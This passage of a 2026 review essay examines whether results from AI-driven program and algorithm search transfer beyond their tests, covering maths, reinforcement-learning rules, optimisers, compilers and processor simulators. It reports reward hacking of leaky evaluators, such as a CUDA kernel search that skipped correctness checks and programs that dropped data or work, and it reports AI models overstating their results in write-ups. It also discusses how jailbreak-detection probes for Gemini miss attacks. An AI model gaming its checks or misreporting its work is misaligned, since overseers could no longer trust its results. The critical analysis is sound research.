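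The comparison suggests that evolving on several cases helps, but the general version also received extra tuning, which may account for part of its lead. Every run started from an existing record, so the test shows that the procedure can improve good arrangements across a range of sizes but not that it can find them from scratch.

The 2026 circle-packing solver is weaker evidence, although its main result looks similar. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, had Claude Fable 5.1 evolve one solver for 12 different numbers of circles, for $28. The solver fits the circles into a square and tries to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The run beat ten records on Packomania, a public catalogue, by 2.4% to 5.4%.

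But Sander's table of results shows that the simple starting solver beat all ten records before any evolution took place. Evolution contributed less than a quarter of the total gain. The old records were also weak. The record for 102 circles was 5.055, lower than the 5.164 for 101, although adding one tiny circle to the 101-circle packing would have beaten it. On 26 and 32 circles, two standard test cases for evolutionary code search, the solver set no record.

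### Leaky evaluators and all-or-nothing problems

A construction can't lead to a general result if it violates the conditions of its problem. Georgiev and colleagues encountered evaluators that checked a condition at too few points, as well as programs that exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models. Some searches also settled on valid but trivial solutions, so the team had to redesign the evaluator to avoid them.

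Scoring is especially difficult when the goal is a perfect match between two sets. In *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, Brown, He and colleagues (2025) used OpenEvolve to look for bijections, which pair the objects in two sets one to one, with none left over. All three of their problems involved Dyck paths, staircase-shaped paths that stay on one side of a diagonal. Their evaluator measured how many objects in the second set a program reached, how often it gave two objects the same partner, and how many of its outputs belonged to the second set.

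OpenEvolve found a bijection for one problem after 60 rounds, but it was already known. On a second problem with a known answer, the best program reached 13 of the 14 target objects in the small test case, up from 8 for the best starting program. This was not a solution, because a map that misses one object isn't a bijection, whereas a packing slightly less dense than the record is still valid. GPT-5 had found a correct bijection for the second problem when the researchers simply asked for one. On the third problem, which was open, the search raised the score without finding a proper rule.

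The scores gave the search little guidance. In the successful run, 73 programs produced 26 different maps but only 10 different values for the share of objects reached. A program could also get a perfect score for every size by listing both sets and pairing their objects in order, which doesn't explain why the sets are equally large. Brown and colleagues needed a language model to read the code and give such programs a score of zero.

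A search can also discard a good idea before it is fully implemented. Kravatskiy and colleagues needed about 20 exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro to reproduce a known arrangement of 592 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, even though they gave it the original paper. Intermediate versions had fewer than 100 valid spheres, so a search that keeps only the top scorers would have rejected them.

### The large results of 2026

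The most important AI results in mathematics in 2026 came mainly from models that wrote proofs, not from programs that optimised a score. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes as simple to explain and mathematically deep. The conjecture is that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only slightly faster than n. A single record arrangement couldn't refute it, because the claim is about growth. The disproof needed an infinite family of arrangements and a proof that covered all of them.

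In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company says that a single AI agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation per result, far too little for a large swarm of agents. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so this account relies mostly on the company's own description.

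The 372 results came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model. Picking the best 9% would create a selection bias if the scores were noisy, but a correct proof is no weaker because the model failed on other problems. Those failures do matter for estimating how often the model will succeed. Formal proofs can also have a leaky evaluator, because a computer checks only the statement that someone has written down, which may differ from the intended theorem. A short statement leaves little room for such a mismatch. For example, the release includes a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where mathematicians had been unable to exclude them. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function.

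The Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation method is NP-hard. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. The release also contains direct proofs of the best possible hardness results for a broad class of problems, including MAX-4-CUT, so a better MAX-4-CUT gadget could now add little. AlphaEvolve had improved the MAX-4-CUT limit only about a year earlier.

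Leech and colleagues describe most of the 372 results in the October release as general proofs. They classify only 78, or 21%, as counterexamples, where a single object can be enough, so the release doesn't support the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. The year's most famous result was also a proof. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. By djbinder's account, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

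The share of counterexamples is only a rough guide to how general the results are. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture counts as a counterexample, but it covers infinitely many arrangements, and within a week researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Reuse may take longer when a proof is hard to understand. Moshkovitz could not read the Unique Games paper without help from an AI model, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to find many uses for the ideas in the release once they understand them.

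## Do learning algorithms found by search work on new tasks?

Unlike some mathematical constructions, which are proved to work for every size, learning algorithms have no proof that they will do well on every task, so the evidence has to come from tasks that the search never used. The best evidence that they can work on new tasks is DiscoRL, a learning rule from Google DeepMind that trained agents well in games very different from those used to discover it.

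DiscoRL is an update rule for reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives rewards. After each batch of experience, the update rule adjusts the agent's neural network so that the agent will earn more reward. People normally write update rules as equations. In DQN, a standard algorithm from 2015, the network predicts how much future reward each action will bring. DQN's update rule moves each prediction towards the reward just received plus the predicted value of the next state.

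For an update rule, each environment is a single problem instance. A rule that works on unseen games still serves its original purpose of training agents, so it is a more general solution, not an exaptation.

### How DiscoRL found its rule

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, replaced the equations with a second neural network, the meta-network. It reads an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and sets targets for the agent to move towards. The agent also makes extra predictions that have no meaning at the start, and the meta-network determines what they come to represent. Discovery repeats four steps:

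1. Many agents, each in its own environment, learn with the same meta-network, which is random at first.
2. The meta-network sets targets for each agent, and the agent's network moves towards them.
3. The system measures how much reward the updated agents earn. It then works backwards through their updates to calculate which small change to the meta-network would have increased that reward.
4. The system makes this change to the meta-network.

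After discovery, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch, so only the learning rule transfers, not skill at a particular game.

Oh and colleagues found the first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. They tested it unchanged on two other collections: ProcGen, whose games have randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks. They then added both collections to the Atari games and used all 103 environments to find a second rule, Disco103. Finally, they tested both rules on Crafter, a survival game; NetHack, a dungeon game; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

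Oh and colleagues report that the rules beat or rivalled the best existing algorithms on several of these benchmarks, even where the agents' observations and actions were very different from those in discovery. The rules also worked for larger agents that trained on more data. Some of the extra predictions signalled upcoming large rewards, which is useful in almost any game.

The discovered rules performed better as the discovery set grew from 57 to 103 environments. We can't credit this to variety alone, because the added environments were also harder and the rules also improved with more total experience. Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU cores.

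Before DiscoRL, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) described a rule learned from simple tasks, including small grid worlds, that also worked on Atari games.

### A rule from random games

People had to design all 103 of those environments. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tried to discover a rule from games that random neural networks can generate without limit. In each game, the state is a list of 32 numbers and the agent has four actions. One random network determines how the state changes. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent's action matches the action given by a hidden random strategy, and the other half comes from a network that scores the new state.

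Many random games are useless for learning, so Gaspard kept only those where a version of DQN beat simple strategies such as always repeating one action. Sixteen of these games became the discovery set. Discovery used 225 million steps of experience, compared with about 34 billion for Disco57.

The finished rule trained better agents than its untrained version on all 26 test games. On four random games outside the discovery set, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, about as much as on the games used to discover it. It did worse on six games designed by people. The table shows average scores after 4 million training steps, where higher is better.

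| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

On these games, GREMLIN closed between 19% and 65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN, with an average of 43%. Training was also unreliable, which the averages don't show. On Space Invaders, three of the five agents came close to DQN's score, while the other two did worse than agents with the untrained rule.

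One likely reason for the drop is that the random games give a reward at every step and end after 128 steps. In Acrobot, an agent has to swing a jointed arm to build momentum before it sees any benefit. GREMLIN's agents almost always failed at this task after 500,000 steps, though four of the five had learned it by 4 million. Gaspard can't establish whether the random games were too alike or discovery was too short, because the experiment had only one discovery run.

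A learning rule can do badly on a familiar game when the kind of agent and the length of training are new. Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the four Atari games in the table, although all four were in its discovery set, and on Breakout it barely beat the untrained rule. In discovery, agents saw the screen and trained for 20 to 200 million steps. Gaspard's agents were much smaller, read the console's memory instead of the screen and stopped after 4 million steps.

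### Learning beside a partner

Disco103 came from environments with a single learner. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used it to train an agent beside a teammate that was also learning, so the agent's environment kept changing. They compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a hand-designed algorithm for teams, in simulated robotics tasks and in Overcooked, a cooking game.

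A team's score can rise even if one of its members gets worse, so Luo and Li saved both agents before and after training and tested all four pairings. In short runs of a navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07 with Disco103. But when they paired the trained Disco103 agent with its untrained teammate, the pair scored 0.12 less than two untrained agents, which means the teammate had made up for the agent's decline.

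Disco103 trailed MAPPO on this task in the short test but overtook it with eight times as much training. It then led by 0.09 in team score and by 0.13 in improvement with ten unfamiliar partners.

The teammate's own training also mattered, and its effect depended on the task. In a task where robots shelter each other from the wind, Disco103 learned well when the teammate trained on their shared experience, and badly when the teammate trained in a separate copy of the world. In navigation, agents completed the task with unfamiliar partners 56% of the time after separate training, compared with 46% after shared training.

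In Overcooked, Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners, while MAPPO scored 3.0. MAPPO scored 18.5 with its usual partner, and it did worse with others partly because it had learned habits that made agents block each other. Luo and Li note that the two systems also differ in network size and in how they reuse experience, so the update rule may not explain the whole difference.

### Evolved training code

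DiscoRL's rule is a neural network, which is hard to read. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used evolutionary code search instead, so its discoveries are ordinary programs. A language model rewrites up to five parts of a working algorithm, such as how it measures prediction errors or encourages exploration. The evaluator trains an agent with each candidate on one task. Most candidates get 50,000 training steps, and five finalists get a million steps from each of three random starting points, called seeds.

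The search improved all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. For three widely used algorithms, SAC, PPO and DQN, the median gains were 40%, 84% and 32%. But part of this came from weak starting programs. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, evolution raised SAC's score from 5,094 to 9,054, while CleanRL's public version of SAC scored 11,002 before any evolution. When the search started from public versions on nine tasks, the median gain was only 2.6%. Picking the best of five finalists after three runs each also adds some selection bias.

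The largest gains are even less certain. On one robot task, the average score rose 141-fold, from 6.8 to 965, but the three runs behind that average scored 2.9, 2,887 and 3.9. A user who ran the program once would probably have seen no improvement.

Li and colleagues tested transfer by running four evolved programs on nine simulated movement tasks. Three of the programs beat the baseline on six or seven of the eight tasks they had not evolved on. The fourth, which evolved on a simulated walking robot called Walker2d, beat the baseline on only two and lowered the average score.

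Li and colleagues trace the failure to settings that change after a fixed number of training steps. Programs that based these changes on the fraction of training completed adapted to runs of any length. Likewise, a program that adjusts its limits on error size to recent errors can handle tasks with larger or smaller rewards, which a fixed limit may not suit. The fixed thresholds in FunSearch's packing rules were a similar weakness. Li and colleagues' diagnosis is plausible, but it rests mainly on comparing one good program with one bad one.

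Separate searches also repeatedly found ways to limit the effect of large prediction errors. Standard algorithms square the error, which lets a few large errors dominate learning. Sixteen of the 17 best SAC programs, all five PPO programs and three of the four DQN programs limited this effect. People can state this principle without the code. The agreement between searches is weaker evidence than 24 independent discoveries would be, because these methods were already well known and a language model may suggest them for any task.

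### An evolved detector for Gemini

Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search started from an attention probe, which takes a weighted average over all the words of a prompt, and scored about 2,500 designs.

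The held-out results improved less than the score the search was optimising. Kramár and colleagues think much of a large early gain came from lucky random seeds, as with the agent scaffolds that won by chance. They reduced the effect of luck by training each candidate on several seeds.

They then compared the starting design with two evolved ones, one from early in the search and one from the end. The early program made a simple change, replacing the weighted average with the highest-scoring word so that a long prompt could not dilute the signal from a short attack. The final program added gates, a second kind of pooling and extra penalties during training.

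| Probe | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed known jailbreaks | Overall test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 87.9% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
| Early evolved design | 7.8% | 42.3% | 2.87% |
| Final evolved design | 4.8% | 11.3% | 2.53% |

The search scored candidate probes on attacks in long prompts but not on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The evolved probes were much better than the starting design at catching the long-prompt attacks but worse at catching known jailbreaks. They were better on a second set of jailbreaks, also left out of the search, in which Gemini had rewritten attacks as stories. They missed about 28% of these, compared with 43% for the starting design.

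The overall error hides these differences because it is a weighted average of nine kinds of mistake. When Kramár and colleagues divided the weight on missed attacks by five, the starting design had an error of 0.94% and both evolved designs had 0.96%. The evolved designs also did no better than the starting one on public text-classification tasks with a different language model. Their advantage seems to be mostly on long prompts, the problem Google needed to solve.

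The final program had a lower test error than the early, simpler program under the original weights, so its extra complexity was not simply overfitting. But the two were equal under the other weights, so the simpler program already contained most of what was useful.

### What helps a discovery transfer

A search for kernels makes it easier to separate the causes of good transfer. A kernel is a function that measures how alike two inputs are, and so how much a measurement at one point helps predict the value at another. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical model, uses a kernel to predict a whole curve or surface from a few measurements. In *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026) had coding agents write new kernels using examples from five families of mathematical test functions. The final test used six other families.

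How well the kernels transferred depended on the language model that wrote the candidates. In seven searches with a mix of three models, six of the chosen kernels beat the strongest standard kernel on the new families, and the average reduction in error was 3%. In seven more searches with GPT-6 Astra, all seven chosen kernels did, with reductions of 5.8% to 11.2%. Both sets of searches used the same discovery tasks and permitted the same kinds of program, so these don't explain the difference.

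Suwandi and colleagues also measured how much the results depend on what agents are allowed to build. In one version, agents could only add and multiply kernels from a fixed library. In the other, they could also write new components. The freer version won 11 of 12 paired comparisons and had about 8% less error on the new families.

Letting the search write any function causes a different problem, because many functions are not valid kernels. When language models wrote kernels without restrictions, between 22% and 58% of those that passed a check on random inputs failed at other scales or dimensions. Suwandi and colleagues therefore have agents write the components, which fixed code combines in ways that guarantee a valid kernel. The search can still produce new kernels, but not ones that are valid only on the test inputs.

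A more expressive form can fit the discovery tasks in more ways, so those tasks need enough variety to expose solutions that work only in special cases. Suwandi and colleagues reflected and stretched the inputs at random and sometimes added irrelevant ones, so a kernel could not rely on where a function happened to have its lowest point. They also chose each winner on examples that the search had never used.

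The value of training on varied tasks is harder to measure. DiscoRL improved with more environments, but three of RLDiscover's four programs transferred to similar tasks after evolving on only one. The language model's knowledge of what usually works may have made up for the lack of variety. Gaspard proposes testing this more directly by comparing a fixed set of games with a constant supply of new ones for the same amount of training. Comparisons between kinds of search are also rare. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe lack of them for reinforcement learning.

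How much the new tasks differ from those used in the search also matters, but results on similar tasks may not predict results on less similar ones. Suwandi and colleagues searched for kernels that forecast greenhouse gases, using records of carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide. They then tested the kernels on three other gases, two of which had risen and then declined, a pattern absent from the search data. The kernel chosen on validation data ranked first among 58 candidates on both of those gases. Another kernel did best on the third gas but did worse than the chosen kernel in every test on the two that had declined.

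A new task can also differ in subject matter from the tasks used in the search and still be close to them. For enzyme reactions, GPT-6 Astra's kernel combined response curves from ten known reaction types. On five reaction types not used in the search, it reduced the error by almost half compared with a carefully tuned standard kernel. The new reactions had different mechanisms, but their curves resembled mixtures of the known curves.

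A transferred kernel helps most when there is little data. In tests on simulated patients with diabetes, the search used children and the final test used adults. With two meals' worth of data per patient, five discovered kernels cut the error in glucose forecasts by 38% to 67% compared with the best tuned standard kernel. With six meals, the reduction was only 0% to 23%, because the standard kernel could then learn much of the same pattern from the patient's own data.

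### Inventing a method

People did much of the inventing in all these projects. DiscoRL's designers decided that agents should make predictions without a fixed meaning and worked out how to train the meta-network. RLDiscover started from complete algorithms, and AlphaEvolve started from a working probe. A search that improves such a starting point may still be unable to produce a new approach.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a more direct test of this by the research group Epoch AI. In it, AI models try to develop a training method as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a language model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models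 overstated these results in their write-ups.

The models had a score to improve, so the lack of one can't explain the result. One possible reason is that a new training method may do worse than a well-tuned old one until all its parts work together, which gives a step-by-step search little to build on. Thinking of the idea is also only part of the work, since two newer models that already knew about the human method did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

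This result doesn't show that AI models can't invent methods. The test covers one method, which people published because it worked, after an unknown number of other human ideas had failed. Matching it within a fixed budget is harder than finding some improvement, and we don't know how often a human researcher with the same budget would succeed. But the result is a reason not to treat success on research benchmarks as evidence of invention. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most such benchmarks consist of narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

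## Do gains from small or simulated tests survive in real use?

Searches for better training methods usually run on small models, because training a large one can take months and cost millions of dollars. Chip designers test ideas in simulators for the same reason. These tests are proxies, or stand-ins for the real goal. A method can win on a proxy for reasons that don't apply at full scale, or its advantage can be much smaller at full scale.

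### Muon, from a speed contest to large models

An optimiser is the rule for changing a network's weights during training. Most large language models have used AdamW, which sets the size of each weight's change separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and his collaborators introduced in late 2024, works on whole matrices of weights. It averages the changes computed at recent training steps, then adjusts the result so that the update is about equally large in every direction instead of mostly along a few.

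Jordan's team tried Muon in a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible. Muon improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35. The runs lasted only minutes, so a method could have won just by helping at the start of training.

Muon worked on large models, but it needed changes that were hard to predict from a contest with short runs on a small model. In February 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that it had trained a 16-billion-parameter model with Muon, after adding a steady pull on the weights towards zero and rescaling the updates. For Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released that July, Moonshot needed another fix because some values in the attention layers grew out of control.

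Muon's advantage also seems to shrink with scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares optimisers on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Optimisers that work on whole matrices, as Muon does, consistently beat those that treat each weight separately. But the best speed-ups over AdamW fell from 1.3–1.4 times on models under a billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. The training time saved therefore fell from as much as 29% to 9%.

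Earlier papers claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times. Part of the difference comes from weak baselines, since better tuning of one common AdamW recipe doubled its speed on a 100-million-parameter model. The measurements stop at 1.2 billion parameters, so they don't show how much Muon saves on a model the size of Kimi K2. Even a 9% saving would be worth $900,000 on a $10 million training run.

### An agent that improves training code

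In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program in which a coding agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the edit if the model improves. He also let an agent work on a 12-layer model for about two days, and it found about 20 helpful changes. He reported that all of them also helped a 24-layer model. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or by about 11%.

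This is good evidence that the gains transfer across a modest change in scale, though both models were tiny by current standards. Several of the changes corrected settings that Karpathy had not tuned, so finding them may not have required a language model.

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared such agents with standard tuning methods on Karpathy's task. The model being trained had about 50 million parameters, and each method got 24 hours of training time on one chip, not counting the time language models took to answer. The standard methods could change only 14 settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rates. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The starting program scored about 0.991.

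| Method | What it could change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| TPE, a standard tuning method | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any training code | 0.9814 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any training code | 0.9770 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

TPE did as well as an agent that could rewrite the whole training program. Tuning Karpathy's original code could therefore produce results at least as good as any the agents reached by editing it. The best result came from Centaur, a hybrid in which another standard method, CMA-ES, runs the search and the language model may replace its proposal in 30% of trials. Each figure averages only three runs, and newer models may do better.

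The five-minute limit also favours changes that fit in more training steps on that particular chip, such as a smaller network. The best settings for a run of several weeks may be different, and none of the scores in the table measure whether they are.

### AlphaEvolve's results inside Google

Google has tested some of AlphaEvolve's discoveries in the systems they were meant for. The best-documented example is a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if most of its processors are idle, so the rule is meant to use up memory and processor capacity together. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule in a simulator that replayed past workloads, and Google then checked it on more recent ones. According to the 2025 AlphaEvolve paper, measurements after deployment matched the simulator's results, and the rule recovers an average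 of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

AlphaEvolve's rule for splitting up large matrices made kernels, the low-level programs that each carry out one operation on an AI chip, 23% faster on average, but it shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by only 1%. The gain on the proxy was real, but a 23% increase in speed saves about 19% of the time a kernel takes, so these kernels must have accounted for only about a twentieth of training time.

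AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips (TPUs). The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But according to the 2025 paper, the software that turns such designs into hardware had independently made the same simplification, so AlphaEvolve's change may not have affected the finished chip.

In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues report that a circuit proposed by AlphaEvolve is now part of the next generation of TPUs, but they don't give its effect on speed or power. They also list many other gains, but don't always say where Google measured them. The table groups the main results by the strongest test reported for each.

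| Result | Reported gain | Where Google measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered | In production |
| Matrix kernels | 23% faster kernels, 1% less training time | On TPUs |
| TPU circuit | No figure | Included in the chip design |
| Spanner, a database | 20% less extra data written to storage | Not stated |
| Compiler rules | Programs nearly 9% smaller | On real programs |
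| Cache rules | Months of design work done in two days | In simulation |

The last two rows appear to refer to Magellan and ArchAgent, two projects built on AlphaEvolve whose papers describe the tests in detail.

### Compiler rules on other programs

A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run. One of its decisions is whether to inline a function, which means copying the function's code into the place that calls it. Inlining often makes a program larger, but can also shrink it by exposing code that the compiler can delete.

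*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) evolved an inlining rule for LLVM, a widely used compiler, to make programs as small as possible. The search scored every candidate on a single program, an internal Google search application. In one version, the language model wrote the rule and a standard tuning tool set its constants, which reduced size by more than 5% within about five hours.

Chen and colleagues then tested the best rule on four later monthly versions of the application. It made them 5.75% to 5.95% smaller than LLVM's own rule did. On more than ten other production programs, the average reduction was 8.79%, slightly more than the 8.52% from a neural network that Google already used for this decision.

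The rule probably did so well elsewhere because its main idea has little to do with search engines. If only one place in a program calls a function, the compiler can inline it, which means copying the function there and deleting the original. LLVM's rule is designed to save space by inlining less, while the evolved rule inlines these functions aggressively. The evolved rule also has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's, although LLVM's rule has to serve more purposes.

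The evidence is much weaker for speed. A search for an inlining rule that makes programs run faster stopped improving before it matched LLVM's own rule, even after a week with a newer model. When the researchers restarted the search from the best earlier rule, it beat LLVM's rule by 0.61%. They measured this on Clang, the same program the search used for scoring, and running times are noisy, so a gain this small could easily disappear on other programs.

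Magellan also worked on a problem from a 2025 contest, which was to divide the work of an AI model among many chips. The search used five public cases, and the final score came from 20 private ones. After a week, its rule for dividing the work was about as good as the top human entries.

### Processor designs in a simulator

*ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) designs parts of processors, and building a processor to test each candidate is too expensive. It searched for cache replacement rules, which decide what data to remove when a cache, a small and fast memory, is full. A simple rule called LRU removes the data that has gone unused the longest.

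SPEC 2006, a standard set of programs, ran about 0.9% faster with one of the evolved rules than with Mockingjay, the best human-designed rule for these programs. Earlier rules had beaten their predecessors by a similar margin. The search scored candidates on up to 100 million instructions from each of 19 programs, and the final test ran a billion instructions from the same 19. The test therefore shows that the gain survives longer runs, but not that it extends to other programs.

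Mockingjay itself shows how much a change of programs can matter. When Gupta and colleagues ran it on recordings of Google's data-centre workloads, it was 9.5% slower than LRU, while SHiP, an older rule, was 2.9% faster than LRU. A new search started from Mockingjay's code, removed most of that code, and after two days produced a rule that was 8.2% faster than LRU. The final test used longer runs of the same 11 workloads used in the search. People had designed Mockingjay without evolutionary search, so narrow adaptation is a risk for anyone who works with a fixed set of benchmarks.

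*ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing test on new programs. The team evolved prefetchers, which guess what data a processor will need next and load it early, for a 2026 competition. The competition supplied one set of programs for training and kept another for the final ranking. On the final set, the evolved design was 3.8% faster than the competition's baseline and 0.3% faster than BertiGO, the winning human design.

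The evolved design's lead was small overall but varied widely between settings. With a single processor core and little memory bandwidth, the design was 4.6% faster than the baseline, compared with 2.6% for BertiGO. On processors with several cores, it was about 1.5% slower than BertiGO.

Simulating several cores is very slow, so Gonzalez and colleagues did it only in the final stage of the search. Before that, they used a single-core test with little bandwidth as a proxy and gave it double weight, reasoning that several cores also have to share bandwidth. The search succeeded on this test but failed with several cores, possibly because cores that share a memory system also interfere with each other in ways that a single core can't reproduce.

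All of these processor results come from simulation. On a manufactured chip, a rule could use too much power or take too long to make a decision. Gonzalez and colleagues rejected designs that needed too much storage, but their simulator doesn't measure chip area or power.

### Overfitting to workloads in systems research

Simulators are just as common in research on networks, databases and cloud computing. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied OpenEvolve to 11 problems in these areas and often matched or beat the best published methods. They also list overfitting to the workloads used in the search as a common failure.

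One problem was to run a job cheaply on cloud machines that the provider can take back at any moment, while still meeting a deadline. The search scored its rules on 30% of the recordings of when such machines had been available. On all the recordings, the best rule saved 7% more on average than the best published one. This test wasn't fully held out because it included the recordings used in the search, but most of the data was new.

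Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, an extended version of that paper, warn that training on a single pattern of availability produced rules that did worse on unseen workloads. The experiment they cite gives little support to this claim. It compares searches using 3% of the training recordings with searches using all of them, and the evolved rule ranked the same against two hand-made rules in both cases.

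Another experiment varied how much detail the language model received about each candidate's results. Savings were 7.7% with only the average cost, 13.0% with the five worst cases added, and 10.2% with a detailed breakdown of every case. Cheng and colleagues attribute the lower savings with the full breakdown to overfitting, although a long list of numbers may also have distracted the model from the main problem.

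A result on network congestion may be a narrow adaptation. In the test, ten computers started sending data to the same receiver at once, and the evolved program cut the average queue by 49% with almost no loss of throughput. Its most useful change was to start each new flow at a tenth of the link's maximum speed. With ten senders, that adds up to exactly the link's capacity. With two senders, most of the capacity would sit unused at first, and with 100, the initial burst would be ten times what the link can carry. The program adjusts its speed later, so it may still work well in those cases, but a test with only ten senders can't show whether it does.

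### Speed-ups that came from the evaluator

Sometimes there is no gain to carry over, because the score came from a flaw in the test. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolves kernels for graphics chips, and reported that many of the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code. Outside users soon found that one kernel with a reported speed-up of about 150 times was about three times slower than the original. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the check for correct answers.

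Gupta and colleagues had a similar problem with their processor simulator. An early cache rule seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4%, several times the real gain they later found. The rule made the cache skip some writes, which the simulator didn't support, so the data was lost. The simulator had a check for this, but the compiler had removed it to save time. Losing the writes left the simulated processor with less work, so it ran faster, but a real processor that lost data this way would be useless.

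Cheng and colleagues found more programs in their own tests that scored well without doing the task properly. One was meant to balance the load among parts of an AI model but gave 97% of them no work. Another cut the cost of sending data between clouds by 90% by leaving out some of the data. These faults were easy to recognise once someone read the code, but in a processor simulator, a lost write and a saved one have the same effect on the final score.

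### When a specialised solution is what the user wants

A solution can be useful even if it works in only one setting. Google's scheduling rule was developed using Google's own workloads, and it had been running for over a year when Google announced it in 2025. Even if it would do badly in another company's data centres, it would still be useful to Google.

Gupta and colleagues argue that computer architects have preferred general designs partly because specialised ones took so much human work to design and test, and that automated search makes it practical to have a different rule for each important program. To test this, they kept the structure of one evolved cache rule and tuned 13 of its constants separately for each SPEC program. This added another 1.5% on average, and more than 5% on some programs. They scored the tuned versions on the same runs used for tuning, which makes sense if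 the processor will run those exact programs.

Whether specialisation pays depends on how often the workload changes. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on a computing job and already has a general rule that saves $1,000 a month on any workload. A specialised rule would save $3,000 a month, but only until the workload changed and the company had to search for a new rule.

Model fees for a search can be very low. Cheng and colleagues paid at most $30 per run in their extended study, though setting up a problem also took hours or days of a researcher's time. Suppose each search costs $6,000 in total, including the work of checking and installing the new rule. If the workload changes every L months, the specialised rule is better when

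(3,000 − 1,000) × L > 6,000,

which means that L must be more than three months.

This assumes that the company replaces the rule as soon as the workload changes. Suppose instead that the company takes a month to notice, and that the old rule adds $5,000 to the cost of the job during that month. The specialised rule then saves $3,000 a month for L − 1 months, but the company loses $5,000 in the remaining month and pays $6,000 for the search. The break-even point rises from three months to seven.

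| Months between changes | General rule, saving per month | Specialised rule, replaced at once | Specialised rule, replaced a month late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,000 | $0 | −$4,000 |
| 3 | $1,000 | $1,000 | −$1,667 |
| 6 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $667 |
| 7 | $1,000 | $2,143 | $1,000 |
| 12 | $1,000 | $2,500 | $1,833 |

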